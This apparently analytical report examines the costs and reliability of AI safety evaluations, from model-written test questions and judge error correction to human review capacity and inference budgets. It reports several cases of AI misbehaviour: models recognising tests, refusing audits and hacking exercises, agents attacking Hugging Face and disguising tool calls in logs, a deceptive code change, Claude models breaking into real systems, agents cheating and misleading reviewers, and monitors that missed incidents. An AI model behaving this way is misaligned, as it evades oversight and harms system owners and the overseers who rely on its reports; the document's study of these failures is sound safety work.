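The amount of reasoning also affects the results. In the test of self-favouring, Gupta and colleagues varied how long the model running the test could reason, then compared the rankings of four Claude models. Agreement between the rankings was 0.38, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every version, but the order of the other three changed considerably.

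Models sometimes refuse to do the work. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used GPT-5.6 as one of the auditors in tests of whether models comply with harmful requests. The study lost two of GPT-5.6's three test conditions because the model refused to run the audits.

A Bloom score therefore means little without the settings that produced it, and two groups can compare their scores only if they used the same settings. People who write questions also have habits and blind spots, but their questions stay the same from one model to the next. Bloom can also produce fixed single-turn questions, which are better for precise comparisons. Bloom is less suitable for checking whether code works or a proof is right, because the judge may not be able to tell.

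### Do models notice that they are being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Four of the 16 models in Bloom's tests repeatedly mentioned that they might be in an evaluation: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.

Anthropic tried to reduce this problem in Petri 2.0 by adding a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before it reaches the target and sends it back for rewriting if something looks implausible. Staff also revised the seed instructions by hand. They added specific names and places, removed remarks suggesting that nobody was watching, and moved the opportunities for bad behaviour to later in the conversation.

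On Claude models, the filter alone reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so about half of the signs remained. The changes also made some models take less initiative, apparently because they missed the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave. A lower score after such a change could easily be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

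Anthropic counted a model's awareness of being tested only when the model put it into words. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that even this can be hard to count, because Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation after the target mentions a test. If the target doesn't mention a test on the second attempt, it is unclear how to classify the run.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure. They showed the target model an audit transcript and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose ordinary Petri audits only 10% of the time.

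They then used more inference on each of the auditor's turns. The auditor writes four drafts. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor rewrites it, and the copy chooses the more realistic version. After two rounds of this, the four resulting drafts are compared in a knockout. By a simple count, this takes 31 model calls per turn, where ordinary Petri makes one.

| Target | Audit chosen as more realistic: ordinary Petri | With extra inference |
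|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

The improvement is real but expensive, and the two strongest models still recognised the audit more than nine times out of ten. The audits also drifted from their instructions, especially with GPT-5.5, because the most realistic next message often doesn't test anything.

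Ahlqvist and colleagues compared the extra drafts with using a similar amount of compute to lengthen the audits from 30 turns to 235. The longer audits found more concerning behaviour but were less realistic. They are therefore better for a group that wants to find as many faults as possible, while the extra drafts are better for one that suspects the target is behaving well only because it has detected the test.

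Changing the software around the target can also help. When the team ran coding audits inside Claude Code, the program Sonnet 4.6 would normally work in, the audit won 21% of comparisons instead of 9%. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts each audit from a real, harmless, public coding session, so the auditor has much less to invent.

Human ratings are a poor guide to whether a scenario will seem realistic to a frontier model. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, built a test of 904 scenarios, some from Bloom and Petri and some written by hand, and asked people to rate 100 of them. The reported average for realism was 4.10 out of 5, but this includes ratings for clarity and relevance. Plausibility scored 3.86 and naturalness 3.91, which are still good ratings. A scenario can evidently seem natural to a person and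 artificial to a frontier model, even if a person wrote it, because a situation that gives an AI system unusual power and a reason to abuse it looks like a test.

### What does a usable question cost?

As with research projects, the figure that matters is the cost per valid result. For test questions, it is:

Cost per usable question = (generation + review) / share that survives + cost of confirming the answer

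Gill and colleagues paid crowdworkers $1,744 for 1,242 answers, or $1.40 each, to confirm the answers to their generated questions. They wanted three answers to every question and kept a question only if at least two agreed.

Suppose a team wants to end up with 500 questions like those in CondaQA, and 72.8% of the questions it generates survive review. It needs to generate 687. If drafting and filtering each question takes 20,000 input and 4,000 output tokens, each would cost 16 cents with Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices used above. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends two minutes on each question.

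| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Generating 687 questions at 16 cents | $110 |
| Reviewing them at $2 each | $1,374 |
| Three answers to each of 500 questions at $1.40 | $2,106 |
| Total | $3,590 |

*The token counts and review time are assumptions. The total leaves out the cost of replacing questions on which the crowdworkers disagree.*

Each usable question costs $7.18, and only 22 cents of that is for generation, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing. A model whose questions passed review more often would save more, because fewer questions would need review for each usable one.

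If a person on the same wage wrote the questions, taking ten minutes for each, and every one was usable, writing would cost $5,000, review $1,000 and the answers the same $2,106. The total would be $8,106, or $16.21 per question. The model-written test costs less than half as much, even though assuming that every question is usable favors the human author. The language researchers in Gill's study rejected about 40% of the human-written CondaQA questions they saw.

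Developing the prompts adds a fixed cost. Gill and colleagues judged 421 questions and 926 edited passages or questions by hand while developing and testing their prompts. At two minutes each, that is about 45 hours, or $2,700. This cost would cancel more than half of the saving on a test of 500 questions, and for a test of 100, writing the questions by hand would be cheaper.

There is a simple rule for when generation pays, leaving out these fixed costs. If a question takes *t* minutes to write and *r* minutes to review, and the same kind of person does both, model-written questions are cheaper when

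share that survives > *r* / (*t* + *r*)

provided that the model calls cost very little and all the human-written questions are usable. In the example, the share only has to exceed 2/12, or about 17%. For an expert question that takes an hour to write and ten minutes to check, it has to exceed one in seven. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid outside researchers, such a question would cost $175 to write and check by hand, so a team could afford to reject a lot of generated ones. But if checking a question takes as long as writing it, more than half have to survive. This is often the case for hard questions, because a reviewer may have to solve the problem from scratch.

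Teams can save on review by checking only a sample. Before accepting a benchmark for the August study of automated researchers, Anthropic's team inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). They checked that the labels were right and that the responses showed the behaviour itself rather than a misunderstanding of the task. This takes perhaps an hour and would have caught the inverted answer key in the 2022 dataset. But even if all 25 questions are correct, up to 11% of the whole set could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

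### Which should a team buy?

Models are usually better value than people for writing scenarios that a judge scores. On the same assumptions as the Petri estimate, a five-turn Bloom conversation would cost about 32 cents with Opus 5.5 in every role, so a set of 100 would cost $32. If "a few days" means three eight-hour days at $60 an hour, the human work on Bloom's four tests cost $1,440, or $360 per behaviour. At ten minutes each, a person could probably write only 36 scenarios in the six hours that $360 buys, and would then have to play the user in every conversation. Bloom can also write new scenarios when the old ones have leaked into training data.

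Generated questions also suit simple checks that a team runs on every new version of a model, where wide coverage matters more than difficulty. *Evaluation Design*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, estimates that an automated pipeline can produce hundreds of good questions in hours, compared with weeks for human authors.

Human authors are worth their higher price when a test has to be difficult, when a few wrong answers could change the conclusion, or when models handle the subject badly. The case for paying them is strongest for a small, hard test that many groups will use for years, because the cost per use becomes negligible and an error would mislead all of them.

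Most safety teams will probably do best with a mixture of model-written and human-written evaluations. Petrova and Burden used models to draft many of their scenarios, wrote others from real incidents, and had people review every machine-written one for realism, difficulty and relevance. A team with less money could have an expert write the definition of the behaviour and ten good examples, as Perez and colleagues did, then read the model's first 25 questions before paying for the next thousand.

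## How much human review does machine output need?

A reviewer can check a test question in a couple of minutes, but reviewing research takes longer. In the August 2026 study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, agents proposed 1,601 training methods and wrote a short paper on each. At 30 minutes per paper and $150 an hour, a researcher would need about 800 hours to read them all, at a cost of about $120,000, while the model calls for the ten main runs cost at most $9,600.

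The model calls for each method cost about $6, which would pay for less than two and a half minutes of the researcher's time. Cheaper tokens raise the cost of review relative to inference. If token prices halved and the team ran twice as many agents for the same money, reading the output would cost $240,000.

Few teams would pay people to read all of the machine output, so software has to select what they review. The cost of the review then depends on how often the software is wrong.

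### How false alarms add up

Suppose an audit produces 1,000 transcripts and the target misbehaves in 2% of them. A judge catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, so it flags 18 of the 20 bad transcripts and 49 of the 980 good ones. Reviewers get 67 flagged transcripts, and only 18 of them (27%) are bad. The other two bad transcripts are among the 933 that nobody reads.

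This judge is right about 95% of transcripts and wrong about most of its flags, simply because there are so many more good transcripts than bad ones. The cost of sorting them out is:

Review cost per finding = (flags × hours per flag × wage) / real findings

| Share of transcripts that are bad | Share of bad ones caught | False-alarm rate | Flags per 1,000 transcripts | Share of flags that are real | Review cost per finding |
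|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 5% | 67 | 27% | $279 |
| 2% | 100% | 5% | 69 | 29% | $259 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 28 | 65% | $116 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 5% | 52 | 3% | $2,154 |
| 0.2% | 90% | 1% | 12 | 15% | $491 |

*Human time only, at 30 minutes per flag and $150 an hour.*

Reducing the judge's false alarms would cut the cost per finding by more than half, while catching every bad transcript would barely lower it. Rare behaviour is expensive to review as well as to find, because there are fewer real cases but just as many false alarms. Even so, the judge is well worth having, since reading all 1,000 transcripts would cost $75,000, or $3,750 for each of the 20 bad ones.

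### Correcting a measured rate for the judge's errors

The same errors distort any rate that a team reports. The judge in the example flags 6.7% of transcripts, more than three times the true rate of 2%. If the team knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here the formula gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. It dates from 1978 and comes from epidemiology, where it corrects for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models used as judges.

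In practice nobody knows the judge's error rates, so people have to label some transcripts themselves and compare. The fewer they label, the less certain the corrected rate. Its standard error is:

√[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁ ] / (*c* − *f*)

Here *p* is the flag rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *c* the catch rate and *θ* the corrected rate. The judge scores *n* transcripts, and people label *m*₀ good ones and *m*₁ bad ones. Having the judge score more transcripts reduces only the part of the error that depends on *n*.

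Lee and colleagues give an example equivalent to a judge that catches 90% of cases, wrongly flags 30% of the rest, and flags 30% of the test set. After correcting for the judge's errors, the estimated rate of real cases is zero, so every flag could be a false alarm. They say about 200 human labels would narrow the confidence interval to less than ten percentage points. By their formula, 200 is enough only if nearly all the labels go to negative cases, and an even split would need about 360. They suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

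Estimating the rate of a rare behaviour takes far more labels. In the audit example, 100 labels of each kind would give a rate of 2%, plus or minus 5 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Narrowing that to plus or minus 1 point would take about 2,500 labelled good transcripts, even if the judge scored an unlimited number. A team could get the same precision without the judge by reading about 750 random transcripts. If the judge's false-alarm rate were 1%, the correction would need fewer than 500 labels and would be the better choice. As a rough rule, the correction saves work on a rare behaviour only when the judge's false-alarm rate is lower than the rate of the behaviour.

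It is often cheaper to review every flagged transcript and a random sample of the rest. In the example, reviewers would read the 67 flagged transcripts and find 18 bad ones. If they then read 300 of the 933 unflagged transcripts and found no bad ones, there would probably be no more than seven left, which would put the true rate between 1.8% and 2.5%. Reviewing these 367 transcripts would cost about $27,500.

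Small sets of labels are common. The 40 transcripts that people scored for Bloom were enough to check its judge roughly but too few to correct for its errors. Even if a judge raised no false alarms on 40 good transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares reviews of scientific papers, used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of review comments. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones. Those three errors are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%, which is a wide range to use in correcting 65,704 verdicts.

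Labels for one model's answers may not reliably correct a judge's scores for another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a judge's quality as its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on biology answers written by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on those by Gemma 3. When Fiedler used one model's labels to correct the scores of both, one biology comparison ranked the worse model first with high confidence. The correction divides by the judge's quality, so with a poor judge even a small mismatch between the models can cause a large error.

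This matters for safety work because many studies compare a model before and after training. The training may change how the model writes, which may change the judge's mistakes. A team should therefore label transcripts from both versions, which doubles the human work. Fiedler also tested a method that starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It worked much better with weak judges, but it also needs separate labels for each model.

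### How long has checking taken in safety work?

Reading time depends mostly on length. The Risky-Bench conversations were short, but agent transcripts can be much longer, and a person reading 250 words a minute can't review many of them.

| Material | Time to read one | Number of transcripts | Time to read all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky-Bench conversations (measured) | 1.5 minutes | 1,750 | 45 hours |
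| UK AISI cybersecurity tests, at 10,000 words each | 40 minutes | 6,390 | 4,260 hours |
| OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, at a million tokens each | 50 hours | 1,300 | 65,000 hours |

*The last two rows are calculations at 250 words a minute. Many of the transcripts were longer than assumed here.*

UK AISI tested nine models on 71 hacking exercises, ten times each. Its staff read a sample of failed attempts from ten exercises, then used keyword searches and a language model to see how common the problems were. The reading soon revealed that one model had refused to take part in at least 30% of its attempts, often by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The success rate alone would have made the model look bad at hacking.

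A fault that common is easy to find, since ten random transcripts from that model would have a 97% chance of containing at least one example. UK AISI did not validate the language model's scan results, so the frequencies it reports for subtler problems are less certain.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was much harder to review. About 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in it during a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 in API credits that OpenAI provided free.

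The model calls work out to about $300 per transcript. At eight hours a day and $150 an hour, the investigators' time on site would have cost about $21,600, so in this case the automated part of the checking cost far more than the human part. A review budget should cover inference as well as wages.

Despite the spending, the analysis agents did not provide a reliable check. They wrote well over a thousand pages, which were hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One agent left out a large amount of data when making a figure, and another invented differences between two datasets. The investigators did not notice these errors for some time. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It described one plainly deceptive act, a malicious code change with an innocent label, without making clear that it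 was deceptive.

METR still says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The team also used people's time well in places. For instance, it checked whether the transcripts were complete by taking 100 random messages from the agents and trying to trace each one to the transcript that produced it. This gave a good estimate of what was missing without anyone reading everything.

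### What did machine screening miss?

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August.

The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (1.9%), which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

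Finding the known cases again is encouraging, but it's weaker evidence than it looks, because Claude did the reading in each search and would have missed any kind of incident that it consistently fails to recognise. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, has already failed in this way. When the company tested it on the incidents, it missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

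People made a similar mistake at first. Anthropic said in its July report that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were simulated. The company then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal activity, and concluded that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It now says it should not have relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Interpreting a flagged transcript can take much longer than the half hour assumed above.

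### A parallel from software security

AI-generated security reports offer a documented parallel to safety research. Models can now search software for vulnerabilities cheaply, but volunteers or specialists have to check the results.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay for reports of security flaws. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*, they received seven reports within 16 hours in January 2026, and had received 20 since the start of the year. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, ended the payments that month. LWN describes his earlier attempts to keep out careless AI-written reports. A form asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, though public shaming helped a little.

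Those reports came from people who hoped to be paid and lost nothing if they were wrong. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 to find and fix vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, had much better reports to review. The model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. When Anthropic published its first update, people, mostly from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of the assessed vulnerabilities valid and confirmed the model's rating of high or critical for 62.4%.

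The reports piled up even though false alarms were not the main problem. Five months into the project, the security vendor VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached the software's maintainers. Anthropic calls human triage and review the "rate limiting step". Better models may produce fewer worthless reports, but they also find more real problems, and somebody has to handle each one.

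These figures call for caution. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that the company has not released enough detail for others to check its claims, and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. The 90.6% also covers only findings that the model rated as serious. A finding that a model calls "confirmed" still needs a human check. When Mythos Preview reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, Stenberg called the term "a little amusing" in a post quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The 39 cases of cheating in the August study call for the same caution, because Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed them, not a person.

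Security findings are probably easier to review than much of safety research, because a reviewer can often check whether a vulnerability is real by running an attack. No such test exists for a claim that a training method makes a model more honest in situations nobody has tried. If skilled reviewers can't keep up with security findings, they will have more trouble with research that takes longer to judge.

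### Could people read what 10,000 agents write?

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how far human review would fall behind if AI companies automated research on a large scale. The calculation is short:

1. Each of 10,000 agents writes 1,000 tokens a second, which comes to 864 billion a day, or roughly a trillion.
2. Each of 1,000 researchers reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. Together they read 600 million words a week, or about 86 million a day.
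3. The agents therefore write about 10,000 times as much as the researchers can read.

The last step compares tokens with words. Converting at three quarters of a word per token gives a ratio of about 7,600, which does not change the argument.

The number of agents is plausible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands at once in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. The speed is more doubtful. Lermen's references include a 2025 Nvidia result in which Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, passed 1,000 tokens a second for a single user. That was a record, and research agents spend much of their time waiting for experiments. The August agents cost about $4 an hour, which would buy at most 200,000 output tokens at $20 per million, or 56 tokens a second. At that pace, 10,000 agents would write about 400 times as much as the researchers could read.

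Lermen answers the point about waiting by saying that other agents would use the hardware in the meantime. This is reasonable, but the estimate then describes 10,000 agents writing at any one moment, so the total number of agents would have to be larger. The assumption about readers errs in the other direction, because nobody reads technical work at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week and understands it.

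Lermen also projects that the ratio will grow from 10,000 to about a million by 2030, if computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months and the number of human readers stays the same. With a doubling time of nine months, it would reach about 400,000. Whether people need to read all those tokens matters more than the exact figure.

Researchers usually don't read everything an agent writes, because most of it is code, failed attempts and notes to itself. Suppose that each of the 10,000 agents produced one short paper every hour and a half, like those in the August study. Together they would write 1.12 million papers a week. At 30 minutes per paper, the 1,000 researchers could read 80,000 in a 40-hour week, or one in 14. Reading only the papers would therefore cut the ratio of agent output to human reading capacity from several thousand to one to 14 to one, and a team could close the remaining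 gap by reading only the most important results.

This is a strong reply to the headline number, but Lermen's main worry remains, because people would still depend on whoever or whatever condensed the full record into short papers. The METR investigation shows how this can go wrong at a smaller scale. If its transcripts averaged a million tokens and a page holds 500 words, the analysis agents compressed the material about two thousandfold. The result was still too long for three experts to check properly, and some of it was wrong.

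### What each alternative to reading leaves unchecked

Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that we can decide whether to trust a piece of work by examining the work itself or the process that produced it. Most real checks do both, as do the methods teams now use to avoid reading all the output.

**Machine monitors** can read every token, and using several kinds helps because they miss different things. In Anthropic's tests on the three incidents it studied most closely, the filters on Claude Fable 5 that block cyberattacks would have stopped all three, and the filters in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two. But monitors that share a model's training may also share its blind spots. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad transcripts, together they miss only 1% when their errors are independent, but still 10% when their errors are identical, in which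 case the second monitor adds cost without catching anything more.

Monitors also depend on accurate transcripts. In the Hugging Face case, agents deliberately disguised tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. METR found only small, obvious trials of the technique, but says that a successful large-scale attempt might not have been visible in the transcripts.

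**Random samples** give an unbiased estimate of how common faults are, including faults that no monitor was designed to detect, but they are poor at finding rare ones. If a team read 150 of the 1,601 August papers and found nothing wrong, the full set could still contain about 32 faulty methods, by the same arithmetic as for rare behaviour in audits. If only one method were faulty, the team would have a 9% chance of reading it.

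Writing a plan before seeing the results makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. This matters in automated research because an agent can produce a plausible story for any result in seconds. In the August study, the software locked each agent's short paper before training began.

A locked paper does not prevent lucky scores, though. In 26 of the 39 cheating cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, which leaves the locked paper accurate. In eight cases, the agent used the paper to mislead the reviewer. Limiting repeated submissions or running a fresh test of the winning method would address lucky scores more directly.

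Short reports save the most human time, but they leave out details, either because the writer judged them unimportant or to conceal them. A reader can find a report clear and its argument coherent without learning that 20 earlier attempts failed. Reports are much safer if the reader can trace any claim to the part of the record that supports it, and if somebody regularly does so.

Lermen warns that this last habit tends to fade. Research on other kinds of automation has found that people stop double-checking once the first few results are right, and that frequent false alarms also make them careless. A team could guard against this by planting known errors among the papers and counting how many its reviewers catch. This would also measure the reviewers' error rate, which all the calculations above assume to be zero.

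A sensible budget would combine these methods. For the August study, people could read the ten winning papers, the 39 cases that the monitors confirmed as cheating, and 150 others chosen at random. At 30 minutes each, those 199 papers would cost about $15,000 to read, which is an eighth of the cost of reading everything but still more than the ten runs' model calls cost. If money runs short, the random sample is the part most worth keeping, because it is the only part that machines didn't help select. However, more reading helps only with mistakes that a reader can recognise, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that most of the mistakes agents leave behind will be ones that readers can't recognise.

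## Should a fixed budget buy a stronger model, more samples or longer reasoning?

Once a team has set aside money for checking, it still has to decide how to spend the rest on model calls. The choice comes down to one equation:

Inference budget = price per token × tokens per run × number of runs

The price per token is an average over cached input, uncached input and output. A stronger model raises this price but may succeed at tasks where a weaker one never would. Longer reasoning uses more tokens per run. This lets a model think longer before answering and lets an agent take more steps, so it can try another idea after one fails. Taking more samples means rerunning the task from the beginning, which helps when a run can go wrong early and never recover.

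The equation leaves out experiment compute and human review. Both can change the answer, since ten runs may produce ten reports to read.

### What repeated sampling should achieve

If a run succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. All of *k* independent runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The arithmetic that gave the number of rollouts needed to see a rare behaviour once also gives coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct answer among the results. A team benefits only if it can identify the correct answer.

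In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that coverage keeps rising with more samples, while the gains from choosing by vote or with a scoring model level off (recounted by Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*). Snell and colleagues found the same year that a smaller model with more computation can match a much larger one, but only on problems the smaller model already solves some of the time.

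### Why ten runs did the work of four

In 2025, Anthropic tested an investigator agent on an auditing game that it had earlier given to teams of human researchers. The target was a model trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. A single agent found the goal in 13% of runs. When an outer agent combined the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

By the formula, four independent runs with perfect selection would reach 43%, and ten would reach 75%. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Boyer, 2025), a set of reading-group notes on the study, describes a "super-agent" that started from ten randomly chosen reports. If the 42% comes from that arrangement, ten runs achieved about as much as four would have with perfect selection. Each run took three to eight hours, so the six extra runs are not trivial.

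Poor selection probably explains most of the shortfall. All the runs investigated the same model from the same starting point, so they should have been close to independent, and about 75% of sets of ten should have contained a correct report. The super-agent therefore seems to have missed the correct report in more than 40% of the sets that contained one.

Shared errors would have made the selection harder. On average only 1.3 of the ten reports were right, and Anthropic says its agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses. If several fixated on the same wrong idea, that idea would have had more support than the correct one. The chance that at least two of ten reports are right is 38%, so the super-agent may have succeeded mainly when two correct reports agreed. This is a guess, but anyone with the reports could easily check it.

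Both success rates may be too high for other targets, because Anthropic used the same game while developing the agent.

### When the same tasks defeat every run

The formula can be badly wrong when *p* is an average over many tasks. Suppose 40 models each have one hidden behaviour, and agents find it in 13% of runs overall. If the rate is 13% for every model, ten runs on each should uncover about 30 of the 40 behaviours. But if the rate is 65% for eight of the models and zero for the other 32, ten runs on each will uncover only eight.

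Yang, Li and colleagues measured this effect separately from bad selection. They had five cheap models attempt each problem three times, and each model then read its own three answers and chose one. The table shows two of the models.

| Problems solved | Qwen3-Next, 60 maths problems | GLM-5, 100 programming problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 31 | 66 |
| Three attempts, by the formula | 53 | 96 |
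| At least one of three attempts actually correct | 38 | 88 |
| Correct after the model chose | 30 | 55 |

*The second row assumes that every problem is equally hard and that selection is perfect.*

Qwen3-Next lost most of the expected gain because all three attempts failed on the same problems. It then chose among its programs so badly that it solved one fewer problem than with a single attempt. GLM-5 wrote a correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55, mostly because the selection step returned no valid choice. Keeping the first program whenever that happened would have raised the score to 78, and running the programs on each problem's public examples would have raised it to 87.

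Selecting answers with the public examples instead of the model used no model tokens and saved 12–49% of the total cost. A team that can test its results automatically should spend its money on attempts rather than a model judge. The maths problems had no such test, but the judge was still barely worth its cost, picking 186 correct answers across all five models compared with 182 for a simple vote.

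Agents running the same model also tend to make the same choices. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name. Assigning agents different research directions is one way to vary their work, though results on how much it helps differ between Anthropic's two studies of automated researchers.

A better tool can help far more than extra runs. For one of the AuditBench models that were sceptical about AI regulation, the formula implies that it would take about 43 default runs to match one run with the text-completion tool.

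### When is a stronger model the better buy?

Suppose a run on a stronger model costs *c* times as much and succeeds with probability *q*. For the price of *k* ordinary runs, a team gets *k*/*c* runs on the stronger model. With independent runs and perfect selection, the stronger model has better coverage when

*q* > 1 − (1 − *p*)ᶜ

The number of runs cancels out, so the same rule applies to any budget that pays for several runs of either kind. When success is rare, the right-hand side is roughly *c* × *p*, so a model that costs twice as much has to succeed about twice as often to match the cheaper one.

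Yang, Li and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 once on each task, which allows a comparison in dollars.

| Task | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, once | Flash, several attempts | Claude Opus 5.5, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 76.7% for $0.051 | 86.7% for $0.176 | 95.0% for $0.103 |
| Programming | 99.0% for $0.013 | 96.0% for $0.077 | 93.0% for $0.028 |
| Tasks across several apps | 48.7% for $0.020 | 50.6% for $0.026 | 92.5% for $0.097 |
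| Work in a computer terminal | 10.0% for $0.307 | 10.0% for $0.438 | 43.3% for $1.93 |

*Success rate and average model-call cost per task, October 2026, with DeepSeek at its peak rate. "Several attempts" means three answers and a choice among them in the first two rows. In the last two it means four plans, of which the agent carries out one.*

On the maths problems, Opus cost twice as much per attempt as Flash. If two Flash attempts had been independent and a perfect selector had chosen between them, they would have solved 94.6% of the problems, almost exactly as many as Opus. In practice, three Flash attempts solved fewer problems than Opus and cost 71% more. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, they would have cost slightly less than Opus but still solved fewer problems.

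In programming, the cheap model was already good enough. Opus's rivals had a small lead there, partly because a software library was missing, and Opus also scored 99% once it was installed. On the two kinds of agent task, Opus was far ahead, and extra planning barely helped Flash. These agents could not undo their actions, so the team couldn't run a task several times and keep the best result. Safety researchers usually work in simulated environments that they can reset, so repeated sampling is more useful to them than this comparison suggests.

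*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) also found that a larger model can outperform a small one given more computation, while using less computation overall. The small models gained most on hard tasks, but a gain of 9 percentage points took 15 to 20 times as much computation.

### When should an agent start again?

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point in a long run at which starting over becomes a better use of an agent's tokens than continuing. They ran four agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space, in sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Software scored every solution.

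The agents were compared with simple repeated sampling. Suppose one team keeps the best of *n* independent attempts and another keeps the best of *m*. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the *n* + *m*, so the first team wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). On the Elo scale, used to rate chess players, every tenfold increase in attempts therefore adds 400 points.

Several of the agents improved faster than this at first, because they could learn from their earlier attempts. Later they all improved more slowly, and an extra million tokens would have helped more in a new session. An agent running Kimi K2.7 on one packing problem reached that point at about 38 million tokens.

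With a budget of 100 million tokens for that problem, three sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones, by 264 and 355 Elo points respectively. Those leads correspond to finding the better solution about 82% and 89% of the time. Liu and colleagues say that their rule predicted three sessions, but the rule as written rounds 100/38 down to two.

Their explanation is that an agent commits early to one approach and then has trouble abandoning it, however much it improves the details. This fits the results in ResearchGym, where another $10 and 12 hours did not help the best runs. The turning point varies by problem, though, and finding it takes several full-length runs. A team doing a job once could instead restart whenever the score has not improved for a while.

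Longer reasoning also has limits. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) found that more thinking helped, but that the gains from simple methods levelled off. Asking a model to review its own work can even make its performance worse. In the study by Yang, Li and colleagues, Flash completed 78 of 160 app tasks normally, but only 55 when it stopped every two steps to review its progress.

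### Dangerous-capability tests need large budgets

Some safety tests measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. If the token limit is too low, a dangerous model may look harmless.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token limits ten to a thousand times higher than usual. Scores kept rising well past the usual limits on several benchmarks, including those for hacking and advanced maths. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so a test with a fixed limit may underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

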